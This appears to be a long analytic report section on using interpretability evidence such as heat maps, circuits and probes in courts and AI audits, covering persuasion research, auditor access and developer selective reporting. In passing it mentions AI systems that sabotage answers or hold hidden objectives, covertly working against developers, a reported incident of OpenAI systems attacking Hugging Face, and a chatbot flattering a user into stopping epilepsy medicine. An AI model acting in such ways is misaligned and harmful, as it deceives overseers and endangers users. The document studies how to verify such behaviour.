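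*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) proved minimum accuracies for single-layer networks that pick the largest number in a short list. With four numbers between 0 and 63, there are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible lists. A program can check them all, or it can use an explanation of the network to cover many at once. Better explanations made the proofs shorter, but shorter proofs usually guaranteed a lower accuracy.

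Proofs are hard to extend to larger models mainly because an explanation ignores many small effects, and a proof has to allow for all of them pushing towards the wrong answer. If 1,000 ignored terms can each shift a score by 0.01, the worst case is a shift of 10, although random terms would mostly cancel out and typically shift it by about 0.3. In a deeper network, these errors build up from layer to layer until the guarantee is worthless. The paper suggests accepting estimates of typical behaviour instead, but these would not be guarantees.

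The networks in that study also lacked components that almost every chatbot has. Even if proofs were possible for full-size chatbots, each would need a precise statement to prove. "This network picks the largest number" is precise, but nobody has an equally precise definition of a hidden objective. A chatbot guaranteed to answer correctly on 99% of a specified set of questions could still sabotage its answers to the other 1%, and the guarantee wouldn't cover questions outside the set.

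## Whether pictures of a model's workings persuade more than they prove

No proof of this kind covers a full-size chatbot, so a judge or an auditor has to rely on an expert's account of the evidence. The expert will often illustrate that account with a heat map or a circuit diagram, and people may believe such pictures too readily. Many legal commentators have the same fear about brain scans, according to *Misdiagnosing the Impact of Neuroimages in the Courtroom*, and psychologists have tested it on thousands of people.

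A picture persuades too much if it changes people's minds by more than its reliability justifies. Suppose an expert's maps highlight the hospital's text marker in 80% of cases where an X-ray classifier relied on the marker, and in 40% of cases where it didn't. A highlighted marker is then twice as likely if the classifier relied on it, so a juror who had put the chance that it did at 50% should raise it to 67%. A juror who raises it to 90% has treated the map as more than four times as strong as it is.

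The way software draws a map can encourage this mistake. Many programs colour each map relative to its own highest score. If no other part of the image has a larger effect, the marker turns the same bright red whether masking it lowers the classifier's probability from 0.9 to 0.6 or only from 0.900 to 0.897. Circuit diagrams have a similar problem, because they look tidy only after the analyst has left out every connection below some cut-off.

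### Brain images and neuroscience text

In *Seeing is believing*, McCabe and Castel (2008) gave 156 students three short articles about invented brain studies. One made the weak argument that watching television improves maths skills because television and arithmetic both activate the temporal lobe. Each student saw one article with a brain image, one with a bar graph and one with text alone, and rated on a four-point scale whether the reasoning made sense. Students rated the articles with brain images highest, although the images only repeated what the text said.

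A second experiment, with 128 students, compared the brain image with an equally colourful map of brain activity that looked less like a brain. The brain image did better, but the difference was significant only on a one-sided test. In the third experiment, 108 students read a real BBC article about using brain scans to detect lies, and those who saw an image agreed more with the article's conclusion.

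In the same year, Weisberg and colleagues found that words could have a similar effect. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) describes their study, in which 81 novices, 22 neuroscience students and 48 experts rated explanations of psychological findings. Good explanations gave a reason for the finding, and bad ones merely restated it. Some also mentioned brain scans and frontal lobe circuitry, which explained nothing. This irrelevant neuroscience raised the novices' and students' ratings of the bad explanations. It didn't raise the experts' ratings, and it lowered their ratings of the good explanations.

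The result for images did not replicate well. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013) had trouble reproducing it when they tried to build on it, so they ran the third experiment ten more times for *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*. They also repeated Weisberg and colleagues' test of bad explanations five times, then combined their results with the original ones.

| What the researchers added | New participants | Rise in average rating | Share of the scale |
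|---|---|---|---|
| Brain image, McCabe and Castel's third experiment | 108 | 0.26 on a 4-point scale | 8.7% |
| Brain image, combined estimate | 1,971 | 0.07 (95% interval 0.00 to 0.14) | 2.4% |
| Irrelevant neuroscience text, combined estimate | 797 | 0.40 on a 7-point scale (0.23 to 0.57) | 6.7% |

The image effect almost disappeared, but the text effect remained. The image may have added little because the BBC article was already full of neuroscience. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues tested this directly in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*. Irrelevant neuroscience text raised people's ratings, and adding a brain image to the text did not raise them further.

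The text effect has limits too. In an online study of 430 people, Väth and colleagues found that adding irrelevant neuroscience to explanations mostly raised the ratings given by people with less expertise. In a classroom version they had run for years, a total of 887 students gave their highest average ratings to good explanations without neuroscience.

Pictures may still persuade in some cases. *Visual Attention and the Neuroimage Bias* describes the research on brain images as mixed, and KNKX's *'Brain Porn' Not So Seductive After All?* (2013) discusses later work suggesting that these images may have an effect when they are prominent and people have little other information. Ordinary photographs can also make a claim seem truer. In experiments described in *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, people were more likely to believe a piece of trivia about macadamia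 nuts if they saw a photograph of macadamia nuts beside it, although the photograph was no evidence either way. Other researchers have replicated this effect several times.

To explain the difference, Michael and colleagues tentatively suggest that a picture helps people only if they can connect it to something they already know. A brain scan, for example, may mean nothing to someone who doesn't know where the frontal lobes are.

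### Mock jurors and brain scans

Rating an article differs from deciding a case, so Schweitzer and colleagues, in *Neuroimages as evidence in a mens rea defense* (2011), gave written case summaries to 1,476 people eligible for jury service. The defendants had committed violent crimes, and their lawyers argued that a brain defect had prevented them from forming the necessary intent. Some participants also read a neuroscientist's testimony, and some of those also saw a brain scan. Adding a scan to the testimony had no detectable effect on verdicts, recommended sentences or judgments of blame.

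*Neuroscientific evidence in the courtroom*, a review by Aono, Yaffe and Kober (2019), shows how easily these results can be misread. When Schweitzer and colleagues pooled their experiments, participants who got both testimony and a scan returned fewer guilty verdicts than those who got no neuroscience, while testimony alone made no significant difference. This doesn't show that the scan lowered the number of guilty verdicts. Only a direct comparison of testimony with and without a scan isolates the scan's effect, and that comparison found no significant difference.

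Aono and colleagues list eleven experiments that made the direct comparison, each with 73 to 1,170 participants. None found that the image changed the verdict or the sentence. The eleven include one of the two death-penalty experiments in *The impact of neuroimages in the sentencing phase of capital trials*, by Saks, Schweitzer and colleagues.

The testimony itself sometimes had a large effect. In one study of 208 mock jurors, testimony that suggested frontal brain damage made them 12 times less likely to choose the death penalty for a defendant whom another expert had called dangerous. This doesn't show that the testimony misled anyone, since brain damage may be a good reason for mercy.

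Jurors' existing opinions may matter more than the format of the evidence. Scurich and Shniderman (2014), in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, gave people a newspaper article about a neuroscience study. Readers judged the study sound if its result agreed with their beliefs, and criticised the identical study if it didn't. A juror who distrusts AI companies might similarly accept a circuit as evidence that the model was at fault, but reject an equally good circuit as evidence that it wasn't.

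### Data scientists and their own tools

Auditors and officials will often have more training than jurors, but it may not protect them. Kaur, Nori and colleagues, in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), watched 11 data scientists examine a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Some used SHAP plots, and others plots of a simpler model that people can read directly. The researchers had tampered with the data, for example by changing the age of one in ten high earners to 38, which made the predictions spike at that age.

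Only 4 of the 11 noticed the problem with age. One saw the spike, admitted not knowing why it was there, and decided it made sense because the plot clearly showed it. On average, the participants spotted 2.5 of the six kinds of problem in the task. They still rated their confidence that they understood the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw plots with rearranged labels, which made the least important features appear the most important. These participants were about as confident in the explanations as those who saw the real plots, but less confident in the model. An auditor who reacted the same way might reject a sound model because of a faulty explanation. Across the whole survey, about two thirds still gave the model a favourable rating for deployment.

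Some participants trusted SHAP because it was popular. One reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right", which is a poor version of Daubert's general acceptance factor. More experienced participants were less likely to be fooled by the false plots.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) also found that experience makes people more cautious. The study observed 12 experts and 11 novices using SHAP to explore data on *Titanic* passengers. The novices let the plots guide them, while the experts started with their own hypotheses and consulted the plots selectively. But the novices did slightly better on a quiz about the data and model, with 81% correct against 74%, apparently because they had studied the plots more thoroughly. With so few people, that gap could easily be due to chance.

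### When the explanation supports a wrong answer

The brain-image experiments mostly measured whether people became more convinced. For a court, it also matters whether an explanation helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 1,626 online participants. An AI system helped them judge whether beer and book reviews were positive and answer logic questions from a law school entrance exam. Some participants saw only the system's recommendation and confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which for the reviews was a set of highlighted words or phrases, much like an attribution map.

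On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI was right 84% of the time. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw highlighted words reached 88%. The explanations did not improve overall accuracy on that task, and they produced no significant gain on the other two.

The averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations of the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Suppose an explanation makes people 2 percentage points more likely to follow right advice and 10 points more likely to follow wrong advice. If the advice is right 84% of the time, the gain is 0.84 × 2 = 1.7 points and the loss is 0.16 × 10 = 1.6 points, so the two nearly cancel. But lawsuits tend to concern cases where the AI was wrong,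 and in those cases explanations only make people less accurate.

The book reviews were an exception. Explanations improved accuracy by about 5 points when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could already see its mistakes on that task. An expert who knows what the lung should look like may likewise use a heat map to catch an error that a juror would miss.

AI systems that review evidence can make the same mistake. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 AI models as judges of other systems' answers. On average, the judges rejected wrong answers about 13 percentage points less often when the answers came with a plausible explanation. Ordinary explanations lowered the rejection rate as much as those written to persuade. Two of the models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, instead rejected wrong answers more often when given explanations. These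 results matter to auditors because developers already use AI judges to score test transcripts, and a fluent account of a circuit might sway such a judge even if nobody meant to deceive it.

### What carries over to heat maps and circuits

No published experiment seems to have shown mock jurors, judges or professional auditors an interpretability output in a dispute about a model. The closest experiment is *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), in which 199 American mock jurors divided the fault for harm involving generative AI. A third of them gave some of the blame to the AI system. When the researchers explained that the system was not a legal person and could not bear fault, that blame often moved to the victim and the user.

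The study suggests a risk for the man with epilepsy whose chatbot endorsed his decision to stop his medicine, though it didn't test explanations. If his own expert shows a diagram of the components that "decide" to please the user, jurors might blame the model instead of the company that trained it. Once they learn that a model can't pay damages, they might shift some of that blame onto him, which could reduce his compensation.

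Heat maps could be more persuasive than brain scans because they are easier to understand. Even someone who has no idea how the software calculated the map can see that the red patch lies on the hospital's marker. That makes the map more like the photograph of macadamia nuts than a picture of the frontal lobes. A circuit diagram, with its numbered layers and attention heads, is probably closer to the ink blot.

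Testimony about a circuit may carry more risk than the circuit diagram. Väth and colleagues cite research in which people preferred explanations with added lower-level detail, such as a description of a process's smaller parts, in several sciences. "Attention head 9 in layer 9 copies the name" is this kind of detail, and it sounds impressive whether or not it explains the decision in dispute. If descriptions of a model persuade people the way descriptions of the brain do, a judge who excludes the diagram but admits the same description in words will do little to reduce the evidence's influence.

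The mock-jury results are also a weak guide to civil trials. They mostly come from criminal cases in which the scan supported the defence, and the participants usually read a summary instead of watching witnesses. Real jurors deliberate, so a sceptical engineer on the jury could correct the others' mistakes, or a confident one could spread them.

### Exclusion and illustrative aids

Federal Rule of Evidence 403 lets a US federal judge exclude relevant evidence if dangers such as unfair prejudice, confusing the issues or misleading the jury substantially outweigh its probative value, meaning how much it helps to prove a disputed fact. Because the dangers must substantially outweigh the value, a judge would normally admit a map with modest value and a modest risk of misleading the jury. The Sixth Circuit relied partly on this rule when it upheld the exclusion of Semrau's brain scans.

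A lawyer who argues that jurors can't resist a heat map now has little research to cite. The lawyer would do better to show how the particular map misleads, for example because its colours show a difference of 0.003 as a bright red patch. The judge could then order the expert to redraw the map, which is often fairer than excluding it. The judge can also consider whether other evidence would prove the same point. If the expert can testify that removing the marker reversed the diagnosis in 70 of 100 X-rays, the map adds little proof, so even a small risk of confusion weighs more heavily against admitting it.

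Rule 107, in force since December 2024, covers illustrative aids, such as pictures, models or animations, that help jurors understand the evidence or an argument but are not evidence themselves. The judge may allow an aid unless dangers like those in Rule 403 substantially outweigh its usefulness. Jurors can't take it into the jury room unless all the parties consent or the judge finds good cause. Where practicable, the aid must go into the record so an appeals court can see what the jury saw.

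The same kind of picture can fall on either side of this line:

| Picture | What the party uses it for | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing of a circuit | To explain patching results that the expert describes in testimony | Illustrative aid |
| Heat map calculated from the classifier | To prove that the classifier relied on the marker | Evidence, which must satisfy Rules 702 and 403 |
| Invented heat map | To teach jurors how to read one | Illustrative aid |

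A party with a weak heat map may call it an illustration, because Rule 107 does not require proof that a method is reliable. The judge should then ask which admitted evidence the map illustrates. If there isn't any, the party is using the map as proof. Jurors may also miss the distinction between illustration and proof, since they can remember a diagram even after the judge has kept it out of the jury room.

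Auditors and regulators generally have no equivalent of either rule, and the person who decides how much weight to give a picture has usually already seen it. An audit firm could have one reviewer record a conclusion from the numbers before opening the diagram. About a quarter of the participants whose comments Bansal and colleagues analysed similarly consulted the AI only after making up their own minds.

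### Whether warnings and opposing experts help

If evidence is admissible for one purpose but not another, a party can ask the judge to tell jurors to use it only for the permitted purpose. This is called a limiting instruction, and the chatbot's developer would want one for the memo about its probe.

There is little direct evidence that such an instruction would work for interpretability outputs. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* tested a different kind of instruction, which explained how shares of fault turn into compensation. Under some legal rules, a small change in the victim's share can eliminate the entire award. Learning about such a rule rarely changed people's findings of fault. When it did, they tended to justify the change with a new argument unrelated to the rule. Jurors who misuse a memo might also give respectable reasons for their verdict, making it hard for the judge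 to tell whether they had followed the instruction.

Warnings about a method's limits have better support. The British Psychological Society reports on a 2011 experiment in which McCabe, Castel and Rhodes presented student mock jurors with evidence from lie detection by brain scan, the method that Laken used on Semrau. This evidence could be more influential than other evidence, but it swayed the students less once they were reminded of its limitations. The researchers concluded that juries should at least hear about those limitations, but acknowledged that they had used students and short written scenarios instead of a real trial.

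Michael and colleagues' data also suggest that criticism can affect readers more than a picture does. In half of their experiments, the article included about 100 extra words in which experts criticised its claims. Among people recruited through the same online service who saw no image, average agreement was 2.92 without the criticism and 2.62 with it, a difference of 0.30, or about four times the estimated effect of the brain image. This comparison is rough because the figures come from separate experiments. In McCabe and Castel's original version, criticism made people less likely to accept the article's title but did not significantly affect whether they accepted its conclusion.

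If an opposing expert's warning makes jurors equally suspicious of accurate and misleading maps, it helps one side without making the verdict more reliable. Bansal and colleagues saw this problem when a version of their system highlighted evidence for both answers if the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their final decisions were not significantly more accurate.

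Explaining how to read a plot is not enough either. Kaur and colleagues gave their participants tutorials, but few could accurately describe what the plots showed. An opposing expert may do better with a demonstration, such as running the same method on a scrambled network in front of the jury so jurors can compare the two maps.

### A proposed way to show the uncertainty

One proposal, which still needs testing, is to show a heat map only as part of a fixed panel. For the X-ray classifier, the panel might contain the following:

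| Part of the panel | What the viewer sees | Mistake it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Map on a fixed scale | Colours that stand for changes in probability, with the same scale for every map | Taking a change of 0.003 for a large one |
| Map from a randomised model | The same X-ray and method, but with random weights in the network | Taking the outline of the lungs for something the classifier learned |
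| Map with another defensible baseline | The result of a different choice by the analyst | Treating one map as the only possible answer |
| Rerun | "Marker removed: probability falls from 0.9 to 0.6" | Treating a colour as a measured effect |
| Track record | "Highlighted the marker in 80 of 100 models that used it and 40 of 100 that didn't" | Treating the map as certain |

The track record is the most valuable part of the panel and the most likely to be missing. If nobody has measured it, it should be marked "unknown" in the same size of type as everything else. The randomised map could backfire, because if it looks like static, the real map will seem more impressive, even though a difference between the two doesn't show that a method is right.

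An expert presenting a circuit could repeat the search on resampled prompts and draw each connection thicker the more often it reappeared. A connection found in 95 of 100 searches would be a thick line, and one found in 40 would be thin. The expert should also show the circuit's accuracy next to that of a random circuit of the same size.

The panel should also include evidence against the expert's conclusion. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI fact-checking, used a display that could be adapted for this. The display showed the system's verdict and certainty, highlighted which parts of the evidence raised or lowered that certainty, and let people open the evidence themselves. An expert could similarly flag the X-rays where removing the marker changed nothing.

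Researchers could test the panel on mock jurors, using models with planted behaviours. Half the participants would see a map that correctly highlights the marker, and half would see one that highlights it even though the model ignored it. Within each half, some would see the map alone and others the full panel. If the panel cut belief in the misleading map from 70% to 40%, but belief in the accurate one only from 80% to 75%, it would have helped people tell the two apart. If belief in both fell by 30 points, the panel would only have made people more suspicious. With 200 people in each of the four groups, the margin of error on the difference between the two drops would be at most about 14 points, small enough to detect the 25-point difference in the first example.

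## Whether an opponent or regulator can check the evidence

The track record in such a panel should convince an opposing expert only if she can measure it again. To do so, she must be able to run experiments on the model and know which analyses the first expert tried before choosing one. The developer usually controls both, because it keeps the weights on its own servers, employs the analysts and decides what they publish.

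### What each kind of access allows

In early 2024, outside evaluators of leading commercial models could usually do little more than send prompts and read the answers. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argued that rigorous audits need more than this and distinguished four kinds of access. The last column of the table applies these categories to interpretability outputs.

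| Access | What the checker gets | What she could check |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to her own queries | An attribution map made by altering inputs |
| Grey-box | Some internal data, such as activations | A probe reading, if she gets the right activations |
| White-box | Weights, activations, gradients and the ability to retrain the model | A circuit or any other internal finding |
| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documents and internal test results | How the developer reached its finding, and what it left out |

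Casper and colleagues suggest that internal access could help test claims that a model doesn't do something, which queries alone can't settle. For example, if a classifier could not tell from a model's activations whether a user was conservative or liberal, that would be fairly strong evidence that the model doesn't tailor its answers to the user's politics. But the classifier might fail because it is poor. Most chatbots also have to represent what a user has said about politics to reply sensibly, so few would pass this test.

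White-box access doesn't reveal selective reporting. A developer could give an auditor all of a model's weights without disclosing that it had found circuits that contradicted the one it filed. The auditor would learn about those circuits only from the developer's documents, code and staff, so access to these, called outside-the-box access, is as important as access to the weights.

Developers object that auditors might leak the weights. Casper and colleagues answer that an auditor can run any analysis on the developer's servers without being able to copy the model, which they call de facto white-box access. The auditor could also develop tests on a mock model and submit them to run on the real one, or work on site, as nuclear inspectors do. They admit that the details are difficult. Some internal measurements would let a recipient reconstruct the weights, so someone has to settle disputes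 about particular requests. They also note that a developer's employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because competitors regularly try to hire them.

Some evaluators now want more access than this. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) calls for access equivalent to an employee's. It argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's systems attacked the AI company Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

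### When the explainer chooses the explanation

Access matters because the person giving an explanation often has a reason to mislead. Bordt, Finck and colleagues made the general argument in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), which covers explanations that software computes for an already trained model, such as SHAP values. Engineers debugging their own model want an accurate explanation, but a lender who has refused a loan to someone who might sue wants one that is hard to challenge. The law mostly demands explanations in situations like the lender's.

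Defensible methods can give different explanations, and there is no agreed correct one to compare them with, so the lender can pick the one that suits it and the applicant can't prove it wrong. In the scorecard example, the lender could cite income rather than recent inquiries. Bordt and colleagues conclude that such explanations can't provide the transparency lawmakers want when interests conflict, and that lawmakers could often achieve their aims better by other means.

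Circuit analysts have at least as much freedom, as Mahale's thousands of defensible analyses showed. This freedom can make a clean search result worthless. Let *a* be the chance that one search finds nothing in a model with a hidden objective, and *b* the chance that it finds nothing in a model without one. If a developer runs *k* independent versions of the search and files a clean one whenever it gets one, the likelihood ratio of the filing is

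[1 − (1 − *a*)ᵏ] / [1 − (1 − *b*)ᵏ]

Suppose a search comes back clean for 30% of models that have a hidden objective (*a*) and 90% of models that don't (*b*). If the search was chosen in advance, a clean result lowers an auditor's estimate of the chance of a hidden objective from 5% to 1.7%. If the developer can run ten searches and pick which one to report, it can file a clean result for 97% of the models that have a hidden objective, and the auditor's estimate should fall only to 4.9%. Picking among searches weakens the evidence less if their results tend to agree.

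A developer can also report selectively without writing anything false. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which put the central estimate just below a twofold speed-up and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. The evaluator METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. A developer could summarise a borderline probe reading in the same way.

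The owner of a model can also shape it so that explanations of it mislead.

Bordt and colleagues' argument is strongest when the person receiving the explanation has no access to the model, as is the case for most loan applicants. It is weaker in a trial, where each side can hire an expert. If both experts can run the model, the defence's freedom to choose a flattering analysis matters less, because the plaintiff's expert can show how the result changes under other settings. If only one side can run it, the judge has good reason to give that side's explanation little weight.

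### METR inside Anthropic

A few developers have begun to let outsiders check their evidence on the public's behalf. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had started giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access like an employee's. It said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. It also said evaluators should not own shares in the company.

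EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. However, it cannot veto publication, according to 春夏冬's Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026).

An early test of these terms came on November 5 with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It concerned the pace of Anthropic's research rather than a model's internals, but an interpretability audit would face the same problems. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions, saying that the material could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that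 evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the other conditions. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies.

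METR's main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. METR deserves credit for publishing that range, since readers need it to judge how much the result depends on the analyst. But because the data is redacted, readers can't rerun the analysis and have to trust METR's judgement.

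Under the older, stricter terms, Anthropic could have vetoed the *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), which METR published in October, but it removed nothing. That review relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report, whereas the November assessment drew on a much larger amount of secret data. Deeper access can therefore make an evaluator's conclusion better founded but harder for others to check.

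Outsiders can partly make up for this by reviewing the redactions. METR (2026) did so for an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It read the unredacted text and considered how much Anthropic had removed and whether it agreed with the stated reasons. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A reader would have had trouble reaching that second conclusion from Anthropic's public report alone.

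### OpenAI's four assessors

A year earlier, OpenAI's assessors had less freedom to publish. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) said that OpenAI reviewed and approved their publications for confidentiality and accuracy. OpenAI offered to pay all of them, though some declined, and no payment depended on the result.

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. They can publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

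| Assessor | Task | Particular terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | Analysis of model internals to monitor and debug training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
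| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, unpaid; no published results on internal-only models |

Goodfire's work is the most relevant to interpretability evidence but the least like an audit. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of the work as mainly for its own researchers, who will use the findings to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and cites a news report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The work could still make OpenAI's models safer, but before relying on one of Goodfire's circuits as independent evidence, a regulator would want to know who paid for the work, who chose the question and which findings stayed inside OpenAI.

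Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. OpenAI covers computing costs and must approve the staff who take part. These staff get access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' raw written reasoning. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full, unredacted report. Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

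That admission supports the main criticism of the scheme. In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors have narrow scopes, only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved in advance. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, argued that the assessors get deep access to the tools and models that matter most for key safety claims.

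Ahmad's defence is reasonable for a narrow question about one model. It is less convincing when the question is whether a company reported its results selectively, because staff may mention a failed experiment only in a message to a colleague. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research can't publish what it learns in conversation with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentions that an earlier probe gave the opposite answer, and OpenAI declines to confirm this, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions. But OpenAI may not request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

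### What a court can order

None of these agreements directly helps an injured user, but a court can compel disclosures that a developer would not make voluntarily. The contract excerpts OpenAI published in 2025 let an assessor disclose information under a court order, provided that the assessor tries to keep the information confidential and lets OpenAI take part in the proceedings. If the newer agreements have a similar clause, a plaintiff might obtain an assessor's unredacted report.

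She can also ask for the model. In US federal civil cases, Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a party inspect, copy, test or sample an opponent's electronic information, which seems broad enough to cover model weights. Under Rule 26, the request must be relevant and proportionate to the needs of the case. The man whose chatbot endorsed his decision to stop his epilepsy medicine has a weak argument for taking a copy of the model home but a strong one for access to it, because his expert needs the exact model to subtract a direction from its activations.

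A trade secret claim rarely blocks such a request completely. Under Rule 26(c), the judge can issue a protective order that limits who sees the material and how they may use it. For a model, the order could keep the weights on the developer's servers, give access only to named experts and bar them from working for competitors for a time. It should also stop the developer's lawyers from reading an expert's queries, since these would reveal her theory of the case.

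Copyright cases show how an opponent can inspect a developer's data. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a 2024 protocol let the plaintiffs' side examine training data at OpenAI on a secured computer with no internet access. *The New York Times* and other publishers searched OpenAI's training data on virtual machines OpenAI provided. In November 2024, OpenAI's engineers accidentally erased the publishers' search results on one of these machines. They recovered much of the data, but without the original folder structure and file names, so the publishers had to repeat much of their work. OpenAI blamed a change the publishers had requested, but whoever was at fault, opponents who work on a developer's machines risk losing their work if they don't keep their own backups.

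In November 2025 a magistrate judge in the same litigation ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. These orders concern training data and conversations. No published order seems to have let an opposing expert patch activations or train a probe on a commercial model.

Criminal cases about DNA software show the value of access. In *United States v. Johnson*, a federal judge in New York ordered the city's laboratory to give the defence its program's source code under a protective order. The defence expert, Nathaniel Adams, found that the program left some data out of its calculations, which the laboratory had not disclosed. In *Pickett*, the New Jersey case mentioned earlier, the appeals court also ordered access to source code, although the developer had argued that reading the 170,000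 lines would take about eight and a half years. Experts could not evaluate a model by reading its billions of weights, so a court order would have to provide the computing power and software to run experiments on it.

If the parties can't agree on terms, Federal Rule of Evidence 706 lets the judge appoint a neutral expert. In 1996, a federal judge in the silicone breast implant litigation appointed a panel of four scientists to review the evidence that implants caused disease. A neutral interpretability expert could run both sides' analyses, try the settings each side left out, and see secrets that neither side would show the other. A qualified expert with no ties to a developer might be hard to find.

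European courts can also examine secrets without giving them to the opponent. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the EU Court of Justice held that if a company withholds an explanation on trade-secret grounds, it must give the disputed information to the court or data protection authority, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

US procedure leaves a large gap in what an opponent can check. A testifying expert must disclose the facts and data she considered, but the rules usually protect the work of a consulting expert whom the party doesn't call. A party could therefore have a consultant extract twenty circuits and pass only the best one to its witness, and the opponent would probably never learn about the other nineteen. Under Rule 702, a judge could reduce the problem by asking the witness how the result changes across a stated range of settings, and excluding the opinion if she doesn't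 know.

### What a checkable submission would contain

A developer that wants others to rely on an internal finding could file the material they need to challenge it:

| Item | What it should include | Problem it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The exact statement, with its conditions and limits | A narrow result presented as a broad one |
| Model version | A digital fingerprint of the weights, the hidden instructions and the output settings | A study of a different model |
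| Code and data | Everything needed for a rerun, including prompts and a probe's training examples | Mistakes and convenient examples |
| Advance plan | Methods, thresholds and what would count as failure, dated before the first run | A threshold moved after the results came in |
| Full log | Every analysis, including trial runs | A result picked from many |
| Failures | Crashes, contradictory results and discarded runs, with reasons | Missing evidence against the claim |
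| Redactions | What is missing, why, and which conclusions depend on it | A conclusion that nobody outside can check |

OpenAI accepts part of the first item. The company wants each safety claim to specify the risks and conditions it covers, along with its assumptions and limits, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026).

The fingerprint is a short code computed from the file of weights, and changing even one weight almost certainly changes the code. Matching fingerprints prove that two experts studied the same file. The developer should also keep records of which version answered which request, because the fingerprint doesn't show which file customers used.

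The log is the hardest item to verify, because a developer could experiment privately, find a favourable setting and only then register its plan. An embedded assessor could compare the log with records of computer use, though small experiments leave little trace. New test prompts, written by the auditor after the developer had fixed its settings, would help more. A setting that worked only because it suited the old prompts would then probably fail. New prompts wouldn't catch a method that is wrong on every prompt, so the auditor also needs the method's error rate.

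The public could see the file's claim, plan, results and a list of redactions, while the regulator and an opposing expert under a protective order could also see the rest. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said repeatable tests matter alongside access. A second evaluator should therefore be able to rerun the analysis from the file without help from the team that wrote it.

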